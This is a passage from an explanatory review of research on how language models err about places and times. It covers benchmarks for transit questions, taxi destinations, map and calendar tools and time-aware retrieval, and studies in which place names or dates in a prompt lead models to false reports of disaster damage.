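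The effect on stability is also less general than one might infer from the p-value. The published scores average 7.16 for the German records and 8.45 for their English translations, but about 70% of that gain comes from the samples for 2014 and 2020, where many of the German runs scored zero. Some scored zero even at temperature 0, where an answer should match itself. In the other eight years, translation raised the average only from 8.11 to 8.59. The regression also treats all 220 scores as independent, although the 11 scores for each version of a year's sample come from the same records. For TinyLlama, translation lowered the average from 3.4 to 2.1.

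Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao found evidence that models read fragmented dates less accurately, which suggests that writing dates in words might help. The Vienna result does not contradict this, since it does not show whether the durations became more or less accurate.

### What retrieval changed

In the last experiment, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the records through RAG. The software found relevant records by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

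The paper reports that GPT-4 no longer invented station names and that its answers were more detailed and closer to the topic. But it got none of the four trips right, compared with two right and two partly right before. On the temporal questions, it gained two correct answers (the first and last disruptions of the year, and the lines with the most disruptions at peak hours) and lost two (the causes of disruptions per hour, and the three longest incidents).

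The trip from Schönbrunn to the Musikverein shows what went wrong. The route is the U4 to Karlsplatz, and the correct answer is that nothing affects the trip. Without RAG, GPT-4 named the U4 and said its records showed no incident on that line that day. With RAG, it listed a police operation on the U3, a faulty vehicle on the U1 and irregular service on the U6, and advised the passenger to look for another route. The answer seems faithful to the retrieved records, but they were about the wrong lines. The question doesn't mention the U4, so a search for similar text wouldn't favor records about it. The software needed to find the route first and then search for incidents on that line.

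GPT-4's prompt included incident records in both conditions, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing records. It does not show that a model does better with no added context.

The two gains are also weaker than they look. The full question about peak hours requires the number of disruptions on each line, separately for the morning and the evening. GPT-4's answer in the ComputerVisionFans repository names seven lines, gives no numbers and does not separate the two periods, yet it counts as correct. The accepted answer for the last disruption of 2023 is a badly parked vehicle on 21 November. The data presumably end there, since a large city's buses and trams do not go the rest of the year without a disruption, so the answer is wrong for 2023 as a whole, although it matches the dataset.

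Some of the failures were not hallucinations. Asked for the average duration, GPT-4 described the procedure and said that it could not compute the exact figure. Asked for the total duration by time of day, it calculated nine individual durations, all correct to within a minute, but gave the totals as the placeholders "X minutes" and "Y minutes". Li and colleagues attribute such failures to weak logical reasoning about dates. In this reply, at least, GPT-4 handled the subtraction but failed to carry the calculation through many records.

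Retrieval generally handles questions of this kind poorly. An average over a decade depends on every record, and a search that returns only the few most similar records leaves out nearly all of them. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) makes this point about questions that no individual document can answer, such as which profession has the most experienced workers. According to *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025), researchers have mostly studied questions that need only a few pieces of evidence. Longer prompts do not fully solve the problem. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the best model, with a context of 128,000 tokens, scored 92.3% on facts from single documents and 75.5% on counting and comparing across documents. An ordinary database query would compute the Vienna averages exactly, once someone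 had decided how to handle missing end times.

Newer systems leave more of this work to other programs. In *ChatPlanner* (Yang, Xue and Chen, 2026), the model only extracts the start, destination, arrival time and preferences from a request, and a routing algorithm searches the timetable. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) gave models tools for routes, fares and disruptions in six metro systems, and the best model scored 93.6 out of 100 on the automatically checked part. In *LimoBench* (2026), a model with map tools scored 99.3% on street-level location questions. The Vienna scores are therefore a poor guide to what a system with such tools can do in late 2026.

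### Taxi destinations in Chengdu

*A Dataset for Spatiotemporal-Sensitive POI Question Answering* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents POI-QA, a larger dataset from the same year that makes the dependence on place and time explicit. Its questions are based on ride-hailing trips in Chengdu, China, in 2016. Each question gives the day and time a trip began, the points of interest near the pick-up and some of those along the way. The model must predict which points of interest are near the drop-off. Changing either the time or the starting place can change the answer. For example, a trip from an entertainment district on a weekday evening often ends in a residential area.

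Han and colleagues collected places from two Chinese map services and kept 418,579 that had not changed during the period. They matched each trip's start and end to the places within 100 metres, and hired workers to check the results. The final set has 5.4 million questions, in Chinese and English.

The main measure is the hit ratio for a model's top ten guesses. If A is the set of correct labels and G is the set of guesses,

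hit ratio = (number of labels in both G and A) ÷ (10 or the size of A, whichever is smaller).

If five categories are correct and the model's ten guesses include two of them, the hit ratio is 0.4. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which in most cases did better than the other small model tested. The training in the last column used LoRA, a low-compute method that adjusts a small number of added weights.

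| What the model must name | Possible labels | Alone | With RAG | With RAG and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 19 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Medium category | 122 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Subcategory | 959 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Name of the place | over 400,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

RAG more than doubled every score, a much better result than in Vienna. It supplied descriptions of places, and a text search can easily find a single record about one place. The models still rarely named the exact place. With RAG and training, they learned to write names that looked right, which raised a separate score for textual similarity from 0.03 to 0.79, but the hit ratio for names reached only 0.06.

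The paper compares the best model score of 0.41 with a human score of 0.56, but the human score is doubtful. The introduction gives 0.57 and assigns it to the subcategory task instead. The only close match in the results is 0.5644, in a table about questions that crowd workers had reworded, and the surrounding text discusses model scores, so it is unclear whether any people took the test.

The scores on the easiest task are also hard to interpret, because ten different categories chosen at random from the 19 would score about 0.53 by the definition above. That is higher than the best model's score and nearly as high as the supposed human score. The models may have repeated categories or listed fewer than ten, or Han and colleagues may have calculated the ratio differently. The tasks with 122 and 959 categories are more informative, because random guesses there would score about 0.08 and 0.01.

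A wrong prediction about a taxi trip may also be a reasonable guess rather than a hallucination, since nobody can know where a passenger is going from the pick-up point and the first few streets. Han and colleagues found stronger evidence of hallucination when they inspected 50,000 errors by the best model by hand. Some answers named companies that do not exist in the data. Others listed places more than a kilometre apart as being near the same drop-off, although two places within 100 metres of one point can be at most 200 metres apart. A program with the places' coordinates could catch both kinds of error without a record of where the passenger went.

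## Experiments that supply maps, databases and calendar tools

A model that invents a company or misplaces a taxi stop can't check its answer unless someone connects it to a program that can. Several experiments have connected models to such programs and measured the effect. The largest gain was in *LimoBench*, where GPT-6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, answered 3.1% of street-level questions correctly from memory and 99.3% with map tools.

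### Seven operations in one town

*LimoBench* has 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, a university town with 494 points of interest on its map. Seventy use ordinary names and categories, with ten for each of seven operations, and the other 12 use everyday wording such as nicknames. All the places and roads come from one copy of OpenStreetMap. The table shows the seven operations and GPT-6 Luna's scores with tools, in percent.

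| Operation | Sample task | What counts as correct | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocoding | Give the coordinates of a gym | Within 50 metres | 100 |
| Reverse geocoding | Name the place at given coordinates | The right place or address | 100 |
| Direction | Give the direction from a restaurant to a university building | The exact one of eight compass points | 100 |
| Routing | Give the cycling distance between two places | Within 1% or one metre | 100 |
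| Range search | Find the pharmacies inside a rectangle | F1 | 99.3 |
| Nearest places | Find the five supermarkets nearest a school | F1 | 98.9 |
| Spatial join | Find every car repair shop and pub within 200 metres of each other | F1 | 97.2 |

F1 gives partial credit for lists. It is twice the number of places that appear in both the model's list and the answer key, divided by the combined length of the two lists. A model that finds four of five supermarkets and adds a wrong one scores 0.8.

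Without tools, models from several companies scored between 0.5% and 12.0%, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS 120B, scored zero. GPT-6 Luna's 3.1% came almost entirely from compass directions. It got 20% of those right, compared with 12.5% expected from random guessing.

More reasoning barely helped GPT-6 Luna, which scored 4.3% at high effort while taking 28 seconds per question instead of 6 and costing about four times as much. This result fits Kalai and colleagues' account of arbitrary facts.

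Given the same tools, models from several companies scored between 92.2% and 100%. GPT-OSS 120B scored only 73.6% and made more than one failed tool call for every two questions.

The tools multiplied GPT-6 Luna's token use by 7.7, since the model has to process the tools' descriptions and results. The cost only rose 2.2 times, from about 19 to 42 cents per thousand questions, and the average time increased by 0.2 seconds. Answering from memory with high reasoning effort cost more, at 74 cents per thousand questions, and still failed.

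The scores without tools are not hallucination rates, because a missing answer scores zero, just like a false one, and the tolerances are strict. A model that put a 3.3-kilometre bicycle ride at 3.2 kilometres would get no credit, although the difference would hardly matter to a cyclist. But many errors were large. In a preliminary test in four cities, two models missed locations by hundreds of metres to several kilometres. Their errors were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York.

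### A bicycle trip in three tool calls

One routing question is how far it is by bicycle from the Wabash Valley Education Center to a Unitarian Universalist church. The researchers call their tools Limo, and each tool does part of the work.

1. The model calls the geocoding tool with the name of the education center. The tool returns a ranked list of matching places, each with an identifier.
2. The model calls the same tool with the name of the church.
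3. The model passes the two identifiers to the routing tool and sets the travel mode to bicycle. An open-source routing program called GraphHopper finds a path through the street network and returns its length.

The model then outputs the distance. It has chosen the tools and their inputs but has not recalled a location or added up street lengths.

The routing tool does not look up names. If a search for the church fails, the model gets an error message and can try again, whereas a tool that combined the search and the distance calculation might return a plausible distance to the wrong building. But if the model picks the wrong church from the list, the routing tool will still return an exact distance to it.

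A harder question is how far it is to cycle from the barbershop next to Fresh Thyme, a grocery store, to the hotel inside "PMU". PMU stands for Purdue Memorial Union, which appears on the map as Purdue Student Union. The model has to make that connection itself, so it still needs some parametric knowledge to use the map.

On the 12 questions with everyday wording, GPT-6 Luna scored 95.8% at low reasoning effort, 97.2% at medium and 100% at high. It made three mistakes in 108 answers. Two were errors of reference, in which it measured the direction from the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle. It needed five to eight tool calls per question, roughly twice as many as for the plain questions.

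### Why two other toolsets did worse

The researchers gave GPT-6 Luna two other publicly available toolsets that ran on the same map data. It scored 50.8% with the toolset by the developer NERVsystems and 75.8% with the one by the developer a-tsitanov.

Each of these toolsets has a dedicated tool for only four of the seven operations. Perfect scores on those four and zero on the rest would come to 57.1%. NERVsystems' toolset has no tool for directions, nearest places or spatial joins, and the model scored zero on joins. The a-tsitanov toolset has none for directions, routing or joins, but it lets the model write database queries in SQL. That probably explains why the model scored above 57.1% with this toolset, although it still scored zero on routing.

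A model also uses more tokens when it has to work around a missing tool. GPT-6 Luna averaged 19,200 tokens per question with Limo, 32,200 with NERVsystems' toolset and 46,900 with a-tsitanov's.

The comparison favours Limo, because the same team built it and chose the seven operations. Limo also plans routes only by car, by bicycle or on foot, not by public transport, so it could not have planned the trips in the Vienna study. The result is good evidence that a model needs a tool suited to the question, but weaker evidence that Limo is the best toolset for questions in general.

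*GS-QA* (Saeedan, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested the more general approach of having models write database queries. Its 2,800 questions about the United States are based on OpenStreetMap and Wikipedia. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open-weight model Ministral 3 answered on their own, with text retrieval and with SQL.

These systems did reasonably well on simple spatial questions whose answer was a name. Accuracy fell sharply when the answer was a number, when the question needed both the map and Wikipedia, or when the spatial condition was complex. An example is "towards", as in a search for four-star hotels within 50 kilometres of a university in the direction of Los Angeles airport. The query has to compute the bearing from the university to the airport and keep only hotels within 22.5 degrees of it.

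Some of the numerical errors may come from the test's instructions. Saeedan and colleagues told the unaided models to round every number to the nearest ten, which would turn a correct count of three into zero.

### The same map behind the tools and the answer key

The researchers computed the *LimoBench* answer key with the same map copy, geocoder and routing program that Limo uses. A score of 99.3% therefore means that the model almost always used the database correctly. If the map still shows a pharmacy that closed last year, a model gets full marks for recommending it, while a model without tools that correctly left it out would lose marks.

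The shared software also helps the models with tools on routing questions. Two routing programs can choose different streets, and their distances can easily differ by more than 1%. A model that used another good map service might therefore have sensible answers marked wrong.

Restricting the map to one town also makes the task easier because a search for a common street name can't return a street in another state. In a national service, the geocoder would return many more streets with the same name, and the model would have to choose between them. OpenStreetMap's coverage also varies by region, so the tools might return less data for the places where models' unaided answers are least accurate.

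Few of the questions use everyday wording, and the researchers selected those to have one defensible answer. They left out subjective words such as "quiet" and informal areas such as "downtown". One question asks for a cinema within "a short bike ride", which has a clear answer because the nearest cinema is far closer than the next one. Even a perfect map would not be enough to answer a request for a quiet café downtown.

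None of this casts much doubt on the main comparison. Ten questions per operation is a small sample, but chance cannot explain a rise from 3.1% to 99.3%. The benchmark did not test whether the answers match the actual streets, which depends on the map's accuracy.

### Converting dates between calendars

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025), a similar experiment for time, gives a model a calendar program. It tests conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (an Indian calendar). A typical question states today's date in one calendar and asks for the date ten days later in another. Other questions ask when a festival will fall several years from now.

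Converting dates between calendars requires rules and tables that models have learned only partly. For example, 1 June 2024 was the 25th day of the fourth month in the Chinese lunar calendar, which adds a leap month in some years.

Miao and colleagues set the current date to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060 and generated 37,380 questions. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% accuracy without tools. They did worse on future dates and on questions that started from a non-Gregorian date.

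The main remedy was a system called Time Agent, in which GPT-4o receives a description of a conversion function and some examples, then writes a short Python program that calls the function. An interpreter runs the program, and GPT-4o uses the result to answer.

| System | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Six models without tools | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.69 |
| OpenAI o1 without tools | 59.29 |
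| Time Agent | 95.31 |

Web search barely helped, improving GPT-4o's accuracy on future dates by an average of 0.68%. A web page can explain how a calendar works, but the model still has to convert the date itself.

The scores without tools are even weaker than they look. Half the questions ask for a date, and the other half ask whether a given date is right. Miao and colleagues always supplied the right date, so the answer to every question in the second half is "yes". A program that always printed "yes" would score 50% overall, well above the models' average and not far below o1. The models scored about 19 points higher on the yes-or-no questions, which implies averages of roughly 44% on those and 25% on the others, so they must often have rejected correct dates.

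Time Agent's score has the same weakness as Limo's. The conversion function it calls also produced the answer key, so the score could hide an error in the function. For Chinese New Year in 2025, the function's documentation correctly gives the Gregorian date as 29 January, but it gives the lunar date as the 29th day of the first month. Chinese New Year is by definition the first day of that month. This may be only a mistake in the documentation, but if the function really returned that date, Time Agent's wrong answer would match the key and count as correct.

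Even a calendar program without errors may not match local practice. Some countries begin an Islamic month when someone sights the new moon, so the official date can differ by a day from the one a fixed rule gives.

In Wang and Dong's Time Puzzles, by contrast, a code tool lowered GPT-5's accuracy when the puzzles required recall. The results probably differ because Time Agent's function contained the calendar tables and festival dates that the questions needed, whereas GPT-5's code had no record of when an Estonian minister took office.

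### Facts in the prompt instead of tools

A developer can also look up facts beforehand and put them in the prompt. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential test of this in *GeoLLM*. They trained language models to estimate figures such as population density and home values for given locations, and varied how the prompt described each location.

The full prompt contained coordinates, an address and the ten nearest named places, with the distance and direction to each. For a point in midtown Manhattan, the list included Columbus Circle, 0.7 kilometres to the north. The correct density there was 9.0 on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. GPT-3.5 estimated 5.2 from the coordinates alone and 9.0 from the full prompt.

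The table shows r², the squared correlation between estimated and actual population density around the world, after training on 1,000 examples. An r² of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Address only | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Nearby places only | 0.65 | 0.51 |
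| Address and nearby places | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Coordinates alone were nearly useless, and adding them to the names barely helped. The names seem to have helped by prompting the model to use what it had learned about those places. A conventional statistical model given the same information but no stored knowledge of the world reached only 0.34.

This is compatible with Truong and colleagues' finding that coordinates corrected mistakes about direction, because the tasks differ. Their models had to calculate which of two cities was farther north, and coordinates are the right input for that. Manvi and colleagues' models had to draw on memory, and text about Manhattan rarely mentions its latitude.

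The result is limited evidence about factual questions because the models are old, were trained specifically for each task, and produced estimates. Knowing that Columbus Circle is nearby helps a model judge how crowded an area is, but it does not provide a pharmacy's house number or closing time.

Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gives the model facts about a location directly. When a user clicks on a map, a program finds the streets within a set walking distance, counts the shops, services, buildings and residents in that area, and adds the results to the prompt. For one point in central Paris, it found 8,440 residents and 971 points of interest within a 400-metre walk. The model only has to interpret these figures, although some models abandon them when a user contradicts them.

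### Searching by distance

Picking facts by hand is impractical for a large collection, so a search program has to find the relevant ones. Ordinary RAG ranks records by how closely their wording matches the question, which in Vienna gave GPT-4 records of incidents on the wrong underground lines. *DistRAG* (2025) avoids this problem for questions about distance by storing the distances between places and retrieving those.

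A more general method includes distance in the ranking. Arabov, Khaybullina and Naumetova (2026), in *Tatarstan Toponyms*, built a search over 9,023 records of villages, rivers and other places, mostly in the Russian republic of Tatarstan. The search starts from a point, discards everything more than 50 kilometres away and ranks the rest by

score = α × wording + (1 − α) × nearness.

The wording score runs from 0 for the worst textual match among the remaining records to 1 for the best. The nearness score is e^(−d/50), where d is the distance in kilometres, scaled so that the nearest record gets 1. The best value of α in tuning was 0.1, which gave nearness nine times the weight of wording.

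On 500 test questions, this search put the right record first 98.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% when searching by wording alone and 53.6% by distance alone. It failed on six questions. In two cases, places within the search area shared a name, such as two called Krasnaya Gorka. Arabov and colleagues attribute three more failures to misplaced coordinates in the data and one to a record with too little text.

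These scores probably overstate how well the method would work for ordinary users. Ranking by distance alone ignores the question, yet it found the right record more than half the time, so the starting point must often have been very close to the answer. Someone who asks where a village is usually doesn't know of a starting point that close. The low α could then favour the wrong record. Suppose the right village is 40 kilometres away and matches the wording best, while an unrelated village 5 kilometres away is the nearest record and matches worst. The formula gives the right village about 0.55 and the unrelated one 0.90.

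### Searching by date

Methods for dates often use a similar formula. The one in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) is

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age/14),

where age is in days, so a document loses half its credit for freshness every two weeks. A year-old page that matches the question closely, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 0.63. A new page with a similarity of only 0.5 scores 0.65 and ranks higher. That may suit news, but it is a poor rule for opening hours, which can stay the same for years.

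Questions about the past need documents from the right period, not necessarily the newest ones. *FRESCO* (2026) describes TempRALM, a method that adds a score that rises as a document's date gets closer to the date of the question. A document's date can still mislead, since a biography from 2020 may be the best source on who held a job in 1949.

Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, therefore look at dates inside the text as well. Their program, TempoRAG, first classifies a question as current, historical or timeless. For a historical question, it searches a window around the date, starting at about four months either side for an exact day and one year either side for a bare year. A passage that says someone held a post "from 1983 to 1987" counts as an exact match for 1985. (The program discards ranges longer than 45 years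 to avoid confusing lifespans with terms of office, so it would miss a very long reign.)

TempoRAG scored 76.2% on 193 questions about six people or offices that the researchers had held out, compared with 68.4% for a fixed window of two years either side. On 500 questions from TimeQA, an established benchmark, the chosen text contained the right answer 29.6% of the time against 27.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the parts of TempoRAG that narrow the search to the right subject and pick the right sentence. A simple program extracted the answers, so the test did not measure whether a language model would hallucinate less.

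Adding a date to the search query can make the results worse. In *TimelyRAG* (2026), a keyword search scored 0.209 at finding relevant documents. Adding the date in several formats lowered the score to 0.149, while filtering the documents by the correct dates raised it to 0.332. The extra date words probably favour documents that contain them, whether or not those documents describe the right period.

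### Which errors each method can fix

The table matches the methods above with the five errors from the clinic example.

| Method | Unstated place or time | Wrong reference | False recall | Outdated fact | Computation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's location and today's date in the prompt | yes | often | no | no | no |
| Names of nearby places | place only | often | sometimes | no | no |
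| Search by wording | no | sometimes | if a record exists | if the record is current | no |
| Search by distance or date | no | often | if a record exists | more often, if dates are reliable | no |
| Map tools | place, with device location | often | for mapped facts | if the map is current | for space |
| Calendar program | no | no | for calendar facts | no | for time |

A search by distance or date needs a point or a date to start from, so it cannot supply a missing "here" or "now". Limo includes a tool that returns the device's location, which would supply "here". But the published sample questions all name a place or give coordinates, so they do not show whether a model would use the tool when a question required it. Miao and colleagues' questions likewise supply "now" by stating today's date.

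Outdated facts are the hardest to fix because someone has to keep the data current. Saeedan and colleagues stored the map records and database query behind each question in their benchmark so that they could rerun the query and replace the old answer when the map changes. A service that gives directions needs the same kind of maintenance, and a tool call can't reveal a change that nobody has entered in the database.

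Answering "Is the nearest clinic open now?" requires several of these methods together. The device can supply the location and time, and a map tool can find the nearest clinic. The clinic's opening hours, including holiday hours, have to come from a current record, and a program can compare them with the current time. *LimoBench* tested the search for the nearest place, but none of its seven operations involves opening hours or the time of day.

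## Experiments in which context misleads the model or is ignored

Map tools raised accuracy in *LimoBench* because a program computed the answers and the model passed them on. Context can also do harm, because a model may read too much into a detail such as a place name or accept a false statement from a user or document. A model may also ignore evidence in its prompt.

Many of these failures involve a conflict between parametric knowledge and context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between several supplied texts and from contradictions within the model's own knowledge. A model should not always favor its own knowledge or always favor the context. For example, it should trust this winter's timetable over its memory, but not last winter's.

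### Over-reading a place name

Emergency responders who ask a model about a satellite image usually say where it was taken, so that the model can allow for local buildings and terrain. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, tested how this affects the answer. They collected 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024. Each pair showed the same area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with damaged buildings.

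Twenty-seven models were asked whether each image showed buildings that a disaster had damaged or destroyed. For each image, only the opening sentence of the prompt changed. One opening sentence was "This is a satellite image of the port of Beirut, Lebanon." None of them mentioned a disaster. The table shows how often the models reported damage, in percent. A report of damage is a false alarm if the buildings are intact and a detection if they are damaged.

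| What the opening sentence named | False alarms | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no sentence) | 7.4 | 68.5 |
| The place shown | 12.6 | 72.7 |
| The place shown and the month of its disaster | 21.6 | about 77 |
| The place of another disaster | about 9 | about 65 |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5 | 54.5 |

Giving models the correct place name made them more likely to report damage, but no better at telling damaged areas from intact ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show damage. At these rates, a model given no place name would find 34 of the 50 and raise 70 false alarms. Given the name of the disaster site, it would find 36 and raise 120. Given an ordinary place name, it would find 27 and raise 24.

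False alarms rose in 24 of the 27 models when the name was added, including some of the newest. The rate went from 22.2% to 34.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.5% to 8.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception, and its rate fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. Chen and colleagues set reasoning to low wherever a model offered the choice and turned it off for three models, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

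Chen and colleagues used a fixed set of five ordinary place names, including Marseille and the Japanese city of Kofu, and these were also wrong for every image. The 14-point drop in detections therefore measures the effect of a false but harmless-sounding name. They infer that models may miss real damage when a disaster strikes a place with no famous disaster in its past. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require correctly labelled images of new damage in such places.

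On images of intact areas taken after a disaster, naming the place raised false alarms by 5.6 points. When the models also received an earlier image of the same area, the increase was 16.9 points, and all the models showed it. Analysts normally compare the two images, which should make it obvious that nothing has changed.

Less specific information had little effect. Averaged over three wordings of the question, the country, coordinates or date alone each added less than 2 points to the false-alarm rate, while the place name added 6.5 and the name of the disaster added 14.2. With the standard wording, the place and month together also added 14.2 points.

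That last figure needs a caveat, because the intact images were taken before the month given in the prompt. A model told it was looking at Beirut's port in August 2020, the month of the explosion there, had some reason to expect damage. But adding the month also increased the effect on intact areas photographed after the disaster, where the date was not misleading in this way.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the image with a uniform grey rectangle, the models reported damaged buildings 9.2% of the time with the place and month, compared with 0.8% without them. An analyst with a blurry image of Beirut's port from that month would be right to suspect damage, but the models were asked what the image showed, and a grey rectangle shows no buildings.

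### Evidence that memories of disasters cause the false alarms

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to what models have learned about past disasters, mostly from text. They measured ten open-weight models' knowledge of each disaster without images. They tested how strongly each model linked a description of the disaster to the right place, whether it assigned a higher probability to the true account than to an altered one, and how many factual questions it answered correctly.

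Giving the models a disaster's place and month raised false alarms more when they had more knowledge of that disaster. Across the 43 disasters, the increase had a correlation of 0.55 with the models' knowledge, 0.33 with public attention and 0.26 with the death toll. With the place name alone, the correlation with knowledge was 0.46.

Disasters that the models did not recognise provide stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues tested each model on images from four disasters in 2025 and 2026, leaving out any disaster the model knew. In open-weight models, the false-alarm rate was 5.9% without a place and month and 3.6% with them. Attaching the places and months of five famous disasters to the same images raised it to 23.7%. In proprietary models, the three rates were 1.4%, 3.5% and 7.3%, so adding a place and month still raised the rate somewhat, even for disasters they seemed not to know.

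The models' response to dates also fits this explanation. Models that were accurate about when a disaster had happened raised no extra false alarms for dates before it. Their false alarms jumped at the date of the disaster and faded over the next two years. For some models that were less accurate about the date, false alarms peaked exactly 12 months before and after the disaster, apparently because these models matched the month but not the year.

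Chen and colleagues then altered attention, the mechanism that lets each token in a language model draw on information from earlier ones. In nine open-weight models, they blocked every token after the opening sentence from drawing on the place and month. For intact areas photographed after a disaster, the false-alarm rate fell from 32.8% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.6% without any place or month. Blocking only the last position, where the model produces its answer, changed the rate by at most 1.9 points. The place name therefore affects the answer earlier, while the model is processing the question.

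The models still had the visual information they needed. A probe separated damaged from intact areas equally well with and without the place and month, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a sharper image or a better image encoder would not be enough. The researchers could not inspect proprietary models, so they don't know whether those work the same way. They also did not edit a model's knowledge of a disaster to see whether the effect disappeared.

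Larger models may make this error more often. Across 17 models from three families, the effect was 11 points larger for each tenfold increase in parameters. It was also larger in languages with big Wikipedia editions (10.6 points) than in four African languages with small ones (2.1 points). Chen and colleagues attribute the language gap to the amount of text about disasters, but models may also understand a place name less well in a Hausa or Amharic sentence.

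Leaving out the place name does not fully solve the problem, because models can guess the location. Chen and colleagues showed models 204 images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries and asked separately where each was and whether it showed damage. When open-weight models guessed that an image from a country without a recent major war came from a country that had one, they reported damage 19.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they guessed another peaceful country. The guesses may not explain all of this difference, since an image that looks damaged may itself suggest Ukraine. But across all the images, naming a peaceful country lowered reports of damage from 12.8% to 3.3%, and naming a different country with a recent war raised them to 15.0%.

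### Simulated rescues and the cost of safeguards

The same bias affected decisions about where to send help. For each of 21 disasters, Chen and colleagues showed models an intact site and a damaged one, both photographed after the event. In one task, models chose between no action, monitoring, an inspection team and a search-and-rescue team for a single site. They sent one of the teams to intact sites 7.8 points more often when the site had the disaster's place name than when it had an ordinary name. In the other task, models had one rescue team for two sites. They chose the intact site 10.6 points more often when it had the disaster's name and the damaged site had the ordinary name.

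No human analyst took part, and a real coordinator would usually have other information, such as emergency calls. The experiment shows that the bias can affect a recommendation, but not how often a real team would go to the wrong place as a result.

The researchers also tested safeguards against the combined effect of place and month, which was 14.5 points in this part of the study. The table shows how much of the effect remained with each safeguard and what downsides the safeguard had.

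| Safeguard | Effect left (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to rely only on the image | 3.3 | 21.3 points fewer detections |
| Withholding reports of damage with confidence below 95 out of 100 | 4.0 | 20.8 points fewer detections, 26.2% of cases unanswered |
| Answering only if five attempts agree | 13.0 | 17.3% of cases unanswered |
| Withholding answers that change when the place and month are added | 0, by definition | 16.5% of cases unanswered |
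| Letting the model call a damage detector | 6.0 or 7.8, depending on the instruction | 4.3 points fewer detections |

The instruction to rely on the image made models less likely to report any damage, whether or not it was real. Letting models answer "unsure" and asking them to criticize their own answers also reduced the effect, but lowered detections by 20.0 and 14.6 points respectively. Repeated attempts failed because the models consistently made the same mistake, and a majority vote of all 27 models still left an effect of 12.3 points.

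Training on satellite images did not reliably help either. GeoChat, a model specialised in such images, had a false-alarm rate 44 points higher when given the disaster's place and month than when given ordinary place names. The difference was six times as large as in the general model it was built from.

Withholding answers that change when the place and month are added seems to be the most useful of these safeguards where a person can examine the remaining sixth of cases. It requires asking each question twice, and it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

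### Hints, coordinates and collection dates

Ordinary users also add place names that are true but imprecise. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave five models street photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities and asked where each was taken. Some prompts added the sentence "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place 0.5 to 6 kilometres away.

The models repeated the hint almost equally often whether X was near or far, so their errors grew with the distance to X. When the photograph had few clues, the median error equaled that distance, meaning that the typical answer was the hint. When the photograph was more informative, the error was 0.24 to 0.69 of that distance, depending on the model. One of the five models was less accurate with a true hint than with none.

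Repeating the hint is a sensible guess when a photograph shows only a blank wall, as long as the answer is marked as approximate. A warning that the user might be mistaken reduced the repetition but improved accuracy only for informative photographs. Zhang and Wang left out sprawling, car-oriented cities, where "near" can mean a much longer distance.

Models make little use of coordinates written as text. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested six "decision models", which assign probabilities to a list of labels instead of writing an answer. Coordinates alone gave these models too little context to classify everyday photographs or satellite images. This fits the small effect of coordinates on damage reports.

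The same models did infer too much from location when Wongso and colleagues asked them to rate the residents of 2,000 locations on intelligence, morality, attractiveness, likability and work ethic. All six models gave lower ratings to poorer places on all five traits, whereas an unbiased model would rate every location the same or at random.

A date can mislead a model in a similar way. Search tools often record when they fetched a page, which doesn't show when its contents last changed. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models confuse these dates. The researchers gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date, and a question about a date when the newer version was already available.

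In one example, the older version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question is which team he was with on 16 July 2025. In one prompt, the collection date is 16 July for the newer version and 17 July for the older one. In the other prompt, the dates are swapped. The correct answer is the Bruins in both prompts.

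On 595 pages, five open-weight models gave the newer answer 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less often when the older version's collection time matched the date in the question. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the newer answer 3.7% of the time, down from 51.0%. On a separate set of 128 pages, the drop was still 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were explicitly told to ignore the collection time. The drop was also large when the question's date used the name of the month, so the effect did not depend on the two dates being written identically.

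This error does not depend on what a model remembers, unlike the false alarms about disasters. Oh and colleagues repeated the test with 128 invented records, such as one about a fictional company that moves its headquarters, and the losses were 92.2 to 95.7 points. Those records were very short, so the models probably had fewer other clues about which version was current.

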